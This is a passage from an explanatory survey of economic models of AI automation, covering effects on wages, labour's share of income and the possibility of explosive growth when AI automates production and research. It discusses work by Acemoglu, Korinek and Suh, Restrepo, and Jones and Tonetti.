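
In Acemoglu's model, the required return, R(K), can also rise with the capital stock, which would stop expansion once machines cost as much as they produce. He doesn't estimate how strong this effect would be under full automation, because his forecast never comes near it. In the Korinek and Suh model, households also have to save and build the machines year by year, so output grows by 18 percent a year instead of jumping instantly to infinity.

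Acemoglu's long-time co-author reached a similar result with a task model. Restrepo (2025), in *We Wont be Missed*, assumed that computers could eventually do any kind of work, including physical work through machines they control, and that computing power would grow without limit. Output then approaches

$$Y=A\,(Q+\text{human work measured in computing power})$$

where Q is the total amount of computing power. As in the fully automated Korinek and Suh economy, people and machines add to each other's output, and neither limits the other. Restrepo derived this for any way of combining tasks in which doubling all inputs doubles output, so the result does not depend on σ being 0.5.

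In Restrepo's model, output grows at the same rate as computing power. By his figures, the world's computing power rose a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or about 29 percent a year. But he takes the growth of computing power as given, while Korinek and Suh derive the growth of capital from saving. The historical rate is a weak guide to an economy in which computers do nearly all the work, because computing power would then have to grow together with the power plants and factories that supply it.

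Restrepo also found that growth can continue while people keep some tasks. He separates bottleneck work, such as energy production and logistics, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from accessory work, such as crafts and fine dining, which need not. Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, but people may keep some accessory work. In the Korinek and Suh formula, with σ at 0.5, every task is a bottleneck, so any task that people keep limits growth. Their model still produces explosive growth once machines can do every task.

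## What each model implies for wages and labour's share of income

Automation has two opposite effects on wages in both models. It raises output, which makes people's remaining work more valuable, but it also takes tasks away from people, who then crowd into the tasks that remain. Acemoglu and Restrepo call these the productivity effect and the displacement effect. In the Korinek and Suh economy, the wage rises when output grows by a larger percentage than the human share of tasks shrinks, and otherwise falls. When machines take over 4.6 percent of people's tasks and the capital stock stays the same, output rises by only 4.0 percent, so the wage falls by 1.6 percent.

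### Acemoglu's small effects

A TFP gain has to become somebody's income, so for small changes

TFP gain = (capital share × rise in the return on capital) + (labour share × rise in wages)

Workers receive the whole gain if new investment brings the return on capital back to its old level, and less if the return stays higher. In the first case, with a labour share of 0.57, Acemoglu's TFP gain of 0.66 percent raises the average wage by 1.16 percent over ten years, and his lower figure of 0.53 percent raises it by 0.93 percent.

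Acemoglu applied the model to 500 groups of workers that differ by education, age, sex, ethnicity and country of birth. He and Restrepo had found that earlier automation explained 50 to 70 percent of the changes in the US wage structure over four decades, because robots and software took over routine work that particular groups did. AI affects a wider range of jobs, so exposure to it is spread more evenly across groups. Acemoglu therefore expects AI to increase inequality less than earlier automation did, but he found no sign that it would reduce inequality. Wages may fall slightly for women with little education. He also expects the gap between capital and labour income to widen.

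Acemoglu shows that helping low-skill workers do their existing tasks better can increase inequality, which conflicts with a hopeful reading of the early experiments, where the weakest workers often gained most from AI. For example, suppose that in the office that sells reports, a junior employee writes drafts, a senior one checks them, and each earns 0.5. AI then doubles the junior's productivity. With σ at 0.5, output rises by a third, but drafts become so plentiful that their price falls by more than half. The junior now earns 0.44 and the senior 0.89. With σ at 1, both would have gained 41 percent.

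The experiments compared people who did the same job, so they could not detect this effect on differences in pay between jobs. The junior would do better if AI also enabled juniors to do some of the checking, or created new tasks that they are good at. This is one reason Acemoglu cares so much about which tools developers build.

### The race between automation and capital

Korinek and Suh describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and capital accumulation. New machines raise wages because they increase output without taking over more tasks. Automation spreads the existing machines across more tasks and leaves fewer for people.

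When capital is fixed, wages first rise with automation and then fall. At first, capital is so plentiful in the few automated tasks that moving some of it to newly automated ones adds a lot to output. Later this gain shrinks while automation continues to displace workers. The fall can be abrupt. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten units of capital per unit of labour and an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.2, wages climb steeply until machines do about 80 percent of tasks, then soon drop by about 85 percent. When tasks are hard to substitute for each other, labour is more valuable while it is scarce, but wages still eventually fall.

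With the parameters used in the simulations, wages are highest when machines do 58 percent of tasks and workers receive 71 percent of output. The simulations start slightly past that peak, with machines doing 61 percent of tasks and workers receiving 66 percent of output, so more automation without more capital would lower wages from the first year.

*Resolving the Automation Paradox*, a study of the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, reaches the opposite conclusion, that more automation should now raise wages even as labour's share falls. In its model too, wages peak at a labour share that depends on the amount of capital per worker, and the estimates put the actual share above that level in all twelve countries. The Korinek and Suh model can also produce this result if A is higher. At A = 1, with the same starting labour share and return on capital, wages peak at a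 labour share of 56 percent.

The next table shows how much the results depend on investment. It uses the same automation steps as the earlier output table, and in the last column households again add capital until its return falls back to 0.16.

| Share of people's tasks that machines take over | Change in wage, capital fixed | Change in wage, capital grows |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | −2% | +6% |
| 25% | −19% | +49% |
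| 50% | −57% | +176% |
| 100% | −64% | −64% |

As long as people keep some tasks, enough capital turns a large wage loss into a larger gain. With 99 percent of tasks automated, the last column would show wages more than 4,000 times as high, although that would take over 10,000 times the starting capital stock. With 100 percent automated, a worker is worth exactly as much as a unit of capital, and both earn A, which is 0.5, however much capital households accumulate.

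The speed of automation matters because capital takes time to build. In the scenario with AGI in 20 years, capital must at first grow by about 1.9 percent a year to keep wages from falling, so households must invest 26 percent of output, including what replaces worn-out machines. If the capital stock has grown by half when machines do three quarters of the tasks, it must then grow by about 7 percent a year, which requires households to invest 34 percent of output.

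### Collapse and recovery

In the 20-year scenario, wages rise slightly in the first years and collapse before machines can do everything. In the five-year scenario, they collapse after about three years. In both cases the wage settles at 0.5, 64 percent below its starting value of 1.40, while output grows by 18 percent a year. Labour's share of income is then L/(K + L), where L is labour and K is capital. That would be 18 percent with the starting capital stock, and it is 1 percent with 99 units of capital.

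How far wages fall depends on the same uncertain parameter as the growth rate, the cost saving on each newly automated task. The 64 percent fall assumes a saving of 89 percent. If the saving were 45 percent, as in Merali's experiment, full automation would lower wages by 20 percent, and with Acemoglu's 27 percent, by 11 percent. Explosive growth and a severe collapse in wages occur together in this model because both require machines to be far cheaper than people.

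In the burst scenario, wages also collapse within a few years, but they rise above the return on capital again when labour becomes scarce around year nine. If the burst left a tenth of all tasks to people, wages would return to their starting level about four years after the recovery began and could eventually exceed seven times that level. People would still earn very low wages for roughly six years, and the model does not cover how those without savings would manage.

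Wages take a similar path in the extension where each machine suits only one task. After a sudden advance, wages fall while firms build the computing capacity for the newly automated tasks. Wages start to rise once machines have fully taken over those tasks, because adding more capacity no longer displaces workers.

Two other extensions change the long-run outcome. If land or minerals in fixed supply receive 10 percent of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and labour stops being scarce after 25. The fixed supply slows capital accumulation, so automation eventually outpaces it. If AI also automates research and so raises A, the wage rises with A even after labour is no longer scarce.

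All these results assume that displaced workers immediately find other tasks. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes displaced workers' search for new jobs and projects labour's share to 2030.

### How fast automation can go before wages stop growing

When some tasks always remain with people, the long-run outcome depends on the percentage of those tasks that machines take over each year. Korinek and Suh's Proposition 7 gives two thresholds for this percentage. The upper one is the growth rate of a fully automated economy, (A − ρ − δ)/η, which is 18 percent with their parameters. The lower one is that rate times 1 − σ, or 9 percent.

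| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Long-run growth of output | Long-run growth of wages | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 9% | Twice the automation rate | Twice the automation rate | Settles above zero |
| 9 to 18% | 18% | 2 × (18% − automation rate) | Tends to zero |
| Above 18% | 18% | None, the wage settles at A | Tends to zero |

In the Korinek and Suh model, capital keeps up with automation when the automation rate is below 9 percent, and faster automation raises wage growth. Between 9 and 18 percent, investment can't keep pace, so additional automation slows wage growth and adds nothing to output growth. Above 18 percent, the human share of tasks shrinks faster than capital can grow. People eventually have to work alongside machines in automated tasks, and wages collapse even though there are always some tasks that only people can do.

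The March 2024 text of the paper mistakenly states that labour's share tends to one, rather than zero, in the middle case. At an automation rate of 12 percent, for example, output grows by 18 percent a year and wages by 12, so labour's share shrinks by about 6 percent a year and halves every 12 years. In the paper's appendix, capital's share also approaches one at these rates. *Growth, Automation and the Long Run Share* (2021), in which automation responds to the falling price of machines relative to wages, also finds that wages can grow without limit while labour's share goes to zero.

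Business as usual, at 1 percent, lies far below both thresholds. Wages there grow by about 2 percent a year in the long run, as output does. Korinek and Suh report a small decline in labour's share. With the saving behaviour in their simulations, it falls from 66 to about 60 percent after 20 years and would eventually settle near 40. (The formula in Proposition 7 gives 57 percent, because it fixes saving at the high rate of a fully automated economy.)

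The thresholds, like the other results, depend on A. At A = 0.3 they would be 4 and 8 percent, so a pace of automation that raises wages rapidly in the main simulations would lower them.

### Jobs reserved for people

Korinek and Juelfs use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society keeps for people although machines could do it. They give two reasons why these jobs might not last. If AI judges became demonstrably fairer and more consistent than human ones, it would be hard to justify leaving decisions to people. Robots might also become so lifelike that a congregation could not tell a robot priest from a human one.

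Korinek and Suh use the idea to work out how a government could make wages grow as fast as possible in the long run. It would limit automation to the lower threshold, 9 percent of the remaining tasks a year. Wages would then grow at close to 18 percent, but labour's share of income would still tend to zero, though very slowly.

Korinek and Suh applied the policy to the 20-year scenario. The government does nothing until year 14, when technology would first push automation past the permitted path. By then about 12 percent of tasks are left to people. The government then holds automation back, and wages keep growing instead of collapsing. The loss of output is small at first, but it eventually comes to almost all of what the fully automated economy would have produced, because the restricted economy grows quickly but keeps falling further behind.

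This is a useful benchmark, but it would be hard to follow as a policy. The government would have to know A, σ and the share of tasks machines can do, and nobody has measured A or that share. The model also has only one country, so firms can't move their automated work abroad. A government that could redistribute income easily would do better to allow full automation and share the proceeds, since there would be far more to share. The case for holding automation back is strongest where redistribution is politically difficult. Korinek concludes more modestly from the differences between the scenarios that policy should be ready to adapt.

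### Unequal skills

The main Korinek and Suh model treats all workers as identical. In an extension, workers differ in skill, defined as the most complex task each can do. Once machines pass a worker's skill level, they can replace that worker completely, and the worker's wage drops to A. Workers whose skill is still above the machines' level keep earning more.

If there is no limit to how skilled people can be, a shrinking group at the top may see its income rise without bound while almost everyone else ends up earning A. If there is a limit, machines eventually surpass everyone. People with more human capital lose more when machines overtake them, because that capital becomes worthless.

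Inequality is much higher in the extension than in Acemoglu's estimate, partly because the extension ranks all workers on a single scale and assumes that machines overtake them from the bottom up. AI has not followed that order so far. Language models do some of the work of lawyers and programmers, while cleaners and cooks still do most of their work themselves. Acemoglu's finding that exposure to AI is spread fairly evenly fits this pattern better, but it covers a decade of limited automation.

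### Restrepo's economy in which nobody would be missed

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo argues that wages need not collapse even if AI can do all work. In his model, every kind of work has a cost in computing power, which is the amount a machine needs to replace one unit of human work. Once machines do all the bottleneck work,

wage = computing power needed to replace the worker × value of a unit of computing power

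Nobody can earn more for long than the cost of the computing power needed to do their work, because employers would switch to machines. Employers still have reason to pay people, because human work frees computing power for other uses. People who do accessory work that machines have not taken over earn less than this limit, because employers would otherwise automate their work too.

Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI, though individual groups of workers can earn less. Suppose a small number of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced everything the old way. They would earn their old wages there. A competitive economy already uses its workers where they add the most, so the move cannot raise total output. The workers' contribution outside the zone must therefore be worth at least as much as their old wages.

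The argument assumes that the workers need no scarce input other than their own labour. In Restrepo's model, people and computing power are the only scarce inputs, and before AGI people work without machines. He notes that the argument fails if production needs other limited resources, because the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for them.

In the Korinek and Suh economy, people depend on machines from the start. A worker with 4.6 units of capital produces 2.14, pays 0.16 for each unit and keeps 1.40. After full automation, each unit of capital can earn 0.5 elsewhere, so the same capital costs 2.30. A zone that kept the old arrangement would still produce only 2.14 per worker and would lose money. A worker without any capital could do every task alone and would produce 0.5, which equals the wage after the collapse. Restrepo's guarantee therefore holds in this economy only if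 the comparison is with a world without machines. Since today's workers rely on machines, buildings and land, the guarantee is weaker in practice than it sounds.

How wages change during the transition depends on whether computing power or better algorithms are scarce. If AI systems can do a task long before there is enough computing power to use them widely, workers move out of it gradually and total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful but better algorithms are scarce, firms automate each task as soon as a system can do it. Some groups' wages then fall suddenly, and the last drop comes when a machine takes over a group's only remaining task. Meanwhile, people whose work AI can't yet do may earn large premiums.

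Labour's share of income goes to zero on either path. Restrepo shows that it can't exceed human brains' share of the economy's total computing power, counting each person as the computing power needed to replace them. By the estimates he cites, the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations per second and might one day reach 10⁵⁴. A brain may perform 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸.

These figures also suggest that the limit is far from mattering today. Even at 10¹⁵ operations each, eight billion brains have about 8,000 times as much computing power as all the world's computers. If computing power grew at its 1980 to 2007 pace, computers would take about 35 years to match the brains, which would bring the limit on labour's share down to one half. At 10¹⁸ operations per brain, they would take more than 60 years. Faster growth in computing would shorten both periods, and labour's share could fall well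 before either ends for other reasons.

Restrepo writes that if half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in an AGI economy almost nobody would notice. Most income would go to the owners of computing power. He suggests either redistributing it through a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing out what it earns.

Who owns the capital matters just as much in the Korinek and Suh model. If full automation arrived with the capital stock still at 4.6, income per person would rise from 2.14 to 2.80 while the wage fell from 1.40 to 0.50. The model's single representative household would be better off because it owns all the capital, but a household that owned none would lose almost two thirds of its income.

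## Automating research and the possibility of accelerating growth

Korinek and Suh hold the general level of technology, A, constant in their four scenarios. In an extension, AI also does research, which raises A and can make growth accelerate instead of settling at 18 percent a year.

### How growth models treat ideas

Growth models describe research with an idea production function, which relates new technology to the effort that goes into finding it. Korinek and Suh build on one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In its simplest form it is

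$$\dot A=A^{\theta}R$$

Here $\dot A$ is the amount by which technology improves in a year and R is research effort, such as the number of researchers. The parameter θ measures how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. A positive θ means that they help, as when better computers speed up later research. A negative θ means that they make new discoveries harder, because researchers find the easy ones first. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology:

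$$\frac{\dot A}{A}=\frac{R}{A^{1-\theta}}$$

If θ equals one, a constant number of researchers produces constant growth. If θ is below one, growth slows as technology advances unless research effort keeps rising. To hold growth constant, research effort must grow at (1 − θ) times the growth rate of technology.

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that research productivity is falling across many industries, products and firms. Google's *Economic Opportunity* cites their estimate that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years just to keep GDP per person growing at a constant rate.

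Research effort that doubles every 13 years grows by about 5.5 percent a year. If technology grows by 2 percent a year, θ is about −1.7. But A in the Korinek and Suh model corresponds to TFP, which has grown by only about 0.8 percent a year in the United States since 1987. With that growth rate, θ is nearer −6. Both estimates assume that doubling research effort doubles the pace of discovery. If researchers partly duplicate each other's work, θ is less negative.

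### The feedback loop through capital

In the extension, machines can do research as well as produce goods. Leaving out constants, the two production functions are

$$Y=A\,K_Y^{\Phi}L_Y^{1-\Phi}\qquad \dot A=A^{\theta}K_A^{\Gamma}L_A^{1-\Gamma}$$

Φ is the automated share of production tasks, as before, and Γ is the automated share of research tasks. Γ may be lower because research may involve more complex tasks. K and L are the capital and labour in each activity. To simplify the mathematics, Korinek and Suh set the elasticity of substitution at one instead of 0.5. They also assume that households save a constant share of output, that a fixed fraction of capital goes to research and that capital never wears out.

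Suppose technology improves by 1 percent. Output rises by 1 percent, households invest part of the increase, and the additional capital raises output further. By the time this process has run its course, capital has grown by 1/(1 − Φ) percent. Some of that capital consists of machine researchers, so the pace of discovery increases by Γ/(1 − Φ) percent. The higher level of technology also changes the pace by θ percent. Growth accelerates if the two effects add up to more than 1 percent, which is the same as

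$$\frac{\Gamma}{(1-\Phi)(1-\theta)}>1$$

This is the condition in Korinek and Suh's Proposition 11. Once automation pushes the left side above one, the model's output goes to infinity in finite time.

If Γ = 0.3, θ = −1 and machines do 80 percent of production tasks, a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually brings 5 percent more capital, which speeds up discovery by 1.5 percent. But new ideas also become harder to find, which takes away 1 percentage point. The pace of discovery therefore rises by only 0.5 percent, less than the 1 percent improvement in technology, so growth doesn't accelerate. The left side of the condition is 0.75. At 90 percent automation, the same improvement brings 10 percent more capital and a net increase of 2 percent in the pace of discovery. The left side is then 1.5, and growth accelerates.

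The next table gives the share of production that machines must do before growth explodes:

| θ | 30% of research automated | 60% of research automated | All research automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 85% | 70% | 50% |
| −1.7 | 89% | 78% | 63% |
| −6 | 96% | 91% | 86% |

With an elasticity of one, Φ equals capital's share of income, which is about 40 percent in the United States. Every entry in the table is well above that, including those for fully automated research. Trammell and Korinek likewise conclude that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but might not cause one by itself. However, once production is almost fully automated, even a small contribution from machine researchers is enough, whatever the value of θ.

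The elasticity of one matters greatly here because it lets machines make up for a shortage of people without limit. Aghion, Jones and Jones show in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that when the elasticity is below one, growth cannot explode as long as a fixed share of tasks stays with people. They also study steady automation of research, which works like business as usual in production. At σ = 0.5, automating 1 percent of the remaining research tasks a year makes effective research effort grow by 2 percent a year. Technology then grows by 1 percent a year if θ is −1 and by 0.3 percent if θ is −6. Growth is higher than it would be without automation, but it doesn't accelerate.

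### Two types of singularity

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In Type I, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. In Type II, output becomes infinite at a particular date.

Type I can happen when machines do all production while technology improves at a steady rate. If technology, A, grew by 1 percent a year in the fully automated Korinek and Suh economy, and households kept saving 56 percent of output, annual output growth would start at 19 percent and rise to 37 percent after 50 years and 67 percent after a century.

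Type II requires technology to speed up its own improvement. If the growth rate of technology is proportional to its level and starts at 2 percent a year, technology doubles in 25 years. Growth is then twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 12.5 years and the one after that about six. Infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years. Proposition 11 describes this type of explosion. Aghion and colleagues had derived the same condition, but their published proof contained an error, which the economist Philip Trammell found and corrected. In a note on his copy, Jones also links to what he calls an elegant proof by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

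No economy can produce an infinite amount, so the equations would stop describing the world before the date of the singularity, when something they leave out became scarce. Korinek and Suh expect fixed resources such as minerals or energy to limit both production and research eventually, but they do not model those limits together with automated research. The proposition therefore supports the claim that growth would speed up for a while, but does not establish how high it would go.

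The value of θ could also change when machines do the research. People find new ideas harder to reach partly because they must first learn what others have discovered, which takes longer as knowledge grows. An AI system that can absorb far more of the literature may not have that problem. But Aghion and colleagues compare research to fishing, and note that a better fisherman doesn't change what is in the pond. If good ideas are running out, θ will be low for machines too.

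### Research that speeds up other research

The model so far has a single kind of technology. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Davidson, Halperin, Korinek and a fourth economist, divides research into sectors linked in an innovation network, where progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips let researchers run larger software experiments.

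Links between sectors can make growth accelerate even when no sector could sustain an acceleration alone. In a simplified example, a 1 percent improvement in either software or chips raises the pace of discovery by 0.6 percent in the same sector and 0.5 percent in the other. Neither sector can sustain an acceleration on its own, because 0.6 is below one. If both improve by 1 percent, however, discovery in each speeds up by 1.1 percent, and growth accelerates. With any number of sectors, growth accelerates if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these effects exceeds one. Davidson and colleagues add an economic loop, in which higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive when the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

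Their simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, assumes that software research is completely automated. Given that assumption and 5 percent automation in other sectors, a singularity occurs within six years. They also find that bottlenecks do not prevent a singularity if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough. In a 2026 model by Jones and Christopher Tonetti, by contrast, tasks that improve slowly hold growth back.

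Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimated how close AI companies are to a self-sustaining acceleration, one that would continue without additional people or chips. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI benchmarks. By the estimates they used, algorithms become about three times as efficient each year while research effort also roughly triples. A threefold gain in efficiency adds about seven points to the index. For progress to sustain itself, those seven points would have to triple research effort, so each point would have to increase it by about 15 percent.

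Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at about 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. AI had little measurable effect on engineers' productivity then, but Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. Reaching the 15 percent threshold over the same period would have required a roughly elevenfold gain.

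Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the fourfold gain is self-reported and very likely too high, but the threshold is just as uncertain. They also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency, measured across all stages of AI development, grows tenfold a year. With research effort still tripling, that would lower the threshold to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent. They expect that each index point now has a larger effect on research, so the average since early 2025 may understate the current effect.

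All these calculations assume that additional researchers always speed up progress by the same proportion. Trammell (2026) disputes this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because some tests have to wait for the results of others. Millions of AI researchers would also need to avoid repeating each other's work. Trammell argues that the outcome depends on how quickly technology improves researchers' ability to work in parallel. If that ability keeps pace with the number of researchers, the usual results hold. If it grows more slowly, the explosion takes longer, and if it grows slowly enough, automation raises the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. Nobody has measured which of these cases applies.

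### Acemoglu's exclusion and the evidence from 2026

Acemoglu left faster science out of his estimate because he thought large advances were unlikely within ten years. In the lecture slides *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, Oettl (2026) attributes the gap between two leading economic views of AI and discovery to this choice of whether to include AI in the idea production function.

By late 2026, AI was clearly advancing research in mathematics. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026) that in October OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. The company withdrew three the next day because of an error. Acemoglu's forecast was about large advances in science as a whole, and mathematics is an unusually favourable case because a researcher can check a proof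 without a laboratory.

AI companies also use their models heavily in their own research. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a comparison of research decisions, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 percent of the time. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. None of these figures measures the share of research that AI does. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, and a hundredfold increase could have started from a very small base. But the figures do show that Γ is rising quickly in at least one industry.

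The reported effect is smaller across science more broadly. Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science: Early Insights*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41 percent had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses than before, while about 25 percent had a smaller one. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that delays move to later stages of research, such as testing and checking.

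If scientists work 40 hours a week and spend the seven hours they save on research, their effective effort still rises by 21 percent. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the United States needs an increase of that size about every three and a half years just to keep growth constant.

The idea production function gives a rough estimate of the effect on productivity. Suppose research accounts for all TFP growth, which would otherwise be 0.8 percent a year, and θ is near −6. A permanent 21 percent increase in research effort would then raise TFP by about 1.2 percent after ten years, or about 0.7 percent if discoveries took five years to reach production. Either figure is at least as large as Acemoglu's whole estimate of 0.66 percent. Both are probably too high for the time savings in the survey, because TFP also grows for reasons other than research and the backlog of untested hypotheses suggests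 that some of the saved time produces no finished results. Even so, it is hard to justify treating the contribution of faster science as zero, though gains of this size are far too small to produce explosive growth.

### From discoveries to productivity

A discovery raises TFP only when firms use it to get more from their labour and capital. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) describes one of OpenAI's 2026 results, a method for multiplying two large n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 arithmetic operations. Multiplying matrices is most of the work that AI chips do, so a faster method could be very valuable. But the exponent describes how the work grows as matrices get larger, not whether the method is faster at the sizes that chips handle. The discovery won't raise TFP unless it speeds up multiplication in practice.

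Counts of scientific papers have a similar weakness. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites a study by Hao and colleagues of natural science papers from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.6 percent. More productive scientists may have been quicker to adopt AI. If AI draws researchers towards the same well-studied topics, the number of papers will rise faster than the number of useful ideas.

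For many inventions, most of the delay comes after the idea. *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, summarises work by the economist Benjamin Jones, who finds that physical experiments, regulatory approval and adoption limit the speed of innovation even with unlimited AI intelligence. An AI system that suggests ten times as many promising drugs won't lead to ten times as many approvals if the number of clinical trials stays the same.

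Discoveries that do reach production can still raise growth only temporarily. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) give the example of the light bulb, which raised productivity growth while it spread. Once most buildings had electric light, output per hour stayed higher but no longer grew faster because of it. A sustained acceleration requires inventions that keep leading to further inventions.

Cunningham and colleagues allow for an acceleration that is mostly confined to AI research and similar work. They separate narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output in the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate in software and mathematics, where a computer can check the results, while progress elsewhere remained slow. AI companies could finance this for some time from revenue and investors. But the loop in Proposition 11 requires the output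 of the whole economy to rise to pay for more machines. If AI research accelerated without raising that output, the explosive growth in the Korinek and Suh model would not follow.

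## What could hold growth down when AI can do most work

Even if AI can do most work, something else may become scarce and limit output. Some limits cap output, while others only delay its rise. Growth can still be explosive under a cap, since an economy that can grow to twenty times its present size has room for 18 years of growth at 18 percent a year.

### Tasks that stay with people

Aghion and colleagues argued that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". To put a number on this, suppose AI makes some tasks infinitely productive and nothing else changes. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP, and the elasticity of substitution σ is below one, output rises by the factor

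$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

When the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, the exponent is one, so even infinite output in half the economy would only double total output. The table shows new total output as a multiple of its original level.

| Tasks with infinite productivity, share of GDP | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
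| 33% (all cognitive work) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

The formula and the shares for software and cognitive work come from Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They prefer a σ of 0.3. Most estimates of how easily capital replaces labour lie between 0.3 and 0.7. The elasticity between tasks should be lower, because firms can also respond to expensive labour by automating more tasks.

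These gains are too low in one respect, because the formula assumes that the people and machines that used to do the affected tasks sit idle. If they moved to the remaining tasks and were just as useful there, the exponent would be 1/(1 − σ). Infinite output in half the economy would then quadruple the total, as in the office where the drafter moves to checking. With σ at 0.3, infinitely productive cognitive work would raise output by 78 percent instead of 19. The true gain is finite and probably lies between these two cases, since workers may be less useful in their new tasks, as a programmer might be in nursing.

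Whether human tasks limit growth permanently depends on how many of them machines eventually take over. Jones and Tonetti consider an economy in which machines never take over 5 percent of tasks, such as running a kindergarten or caring for a patient with dementia. Growth in that economy eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. If machines take over every task, growth explodes. If the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it, either outcome is possible. In that last case, growth of 10 percent a year in the Korinek and Suh model requires machines to take over 5 percent of the remaining tasks each year if σ is 0.5, or 7 percent if σ is 0.3.

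### Evidence from past automation

Jones and Tonetti used US growth since 1950 to estimate how quickly machines remove such bottlenecks. In their model,

TFP growth = baseline + capital share × (yearly improvement of machines − yearly improvement of people)

The baseline combines people's own improvement at their tasks with any gains unrelated to tasks. In private business from 1950 to 2023, productivity growth was −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2 percent a year. The baseline was only the −0.1, so nearly all the growth came from machines improving faster than people.

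Past growth depended on automating new tasks as well as on improving machines. When machines improve at a fixed set of tasks, those tasks become cheap and make up a shrinking part of total costs. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if firms had automated nothing new after 1950, capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero by 2023 instead of rising to 42 percent, and at least 87 percent of TFP growth would have been lost.

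They also find that switching from a person to a machine brings no gain in itself. A firm switches when the two cost the same, and the benefit comes later as the machine improves. In the Korinek and Suh economy, the full 89 percent saving comes at once. The gradual pattern describes combine harvesters and industrial robots well, but language models may fit the Korinek and Suh pattern better, since running a model often costs far less than a salary as soon as the model can do the task.

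The weakest part of the estimate is the share of tasks that machines do. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. This measurement, which they call "heroic", puts the automated share at 33 percent in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year. If the true pace was half that, the estimated lead of machines over people shrinks from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1, which is too little to support the conclusion about past growth.

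Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future in a model where automation also speeds up research. In one version, machines throughout the economy keep improving at the historical pace. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be with steady growth. Bottlenecks delay fast growth by generations in this version, but growth eventually approaches 19 percent a year if the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero.

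In the other version, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and comes close to 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people always do some essential tasks. If people always do 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to a low rate in both versions, but in the slow version this limit makes no visible difference for 75 years.

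Jones concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of bottleneck tasks. Jones accepts that AI capabilities will keep growing very rapidly but expects only modest effects on total growth in the medium term, according to *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a Conversable Economist blog post on the essay's published version.

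Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI developers to how seriously economists take these bottlenecks. The speed of automation matters at least as much. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a response to a talk by Jones, predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 because it expects automation to come sooner than Jones assumes. Jones and Tonetti regard their two versions as extremes, but even in the fast one, machines initially take over only about 4 percent of the remaining tasks a year, a pace at which the share of tasks left to humans would take 17 years to halve. Historical data can't rule out faster automation by AI, because no earlier technology could attempt so many kinds of work at once.

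### Land, minerals and energy

An economy can build more robots, power plants and chip factories, but it can't make more land or rare earth minerals. Korinek and Suh study such limits by adding an input in fixed supply, M, that receives 10 percent of income. Once labour is no longer scarce, output is

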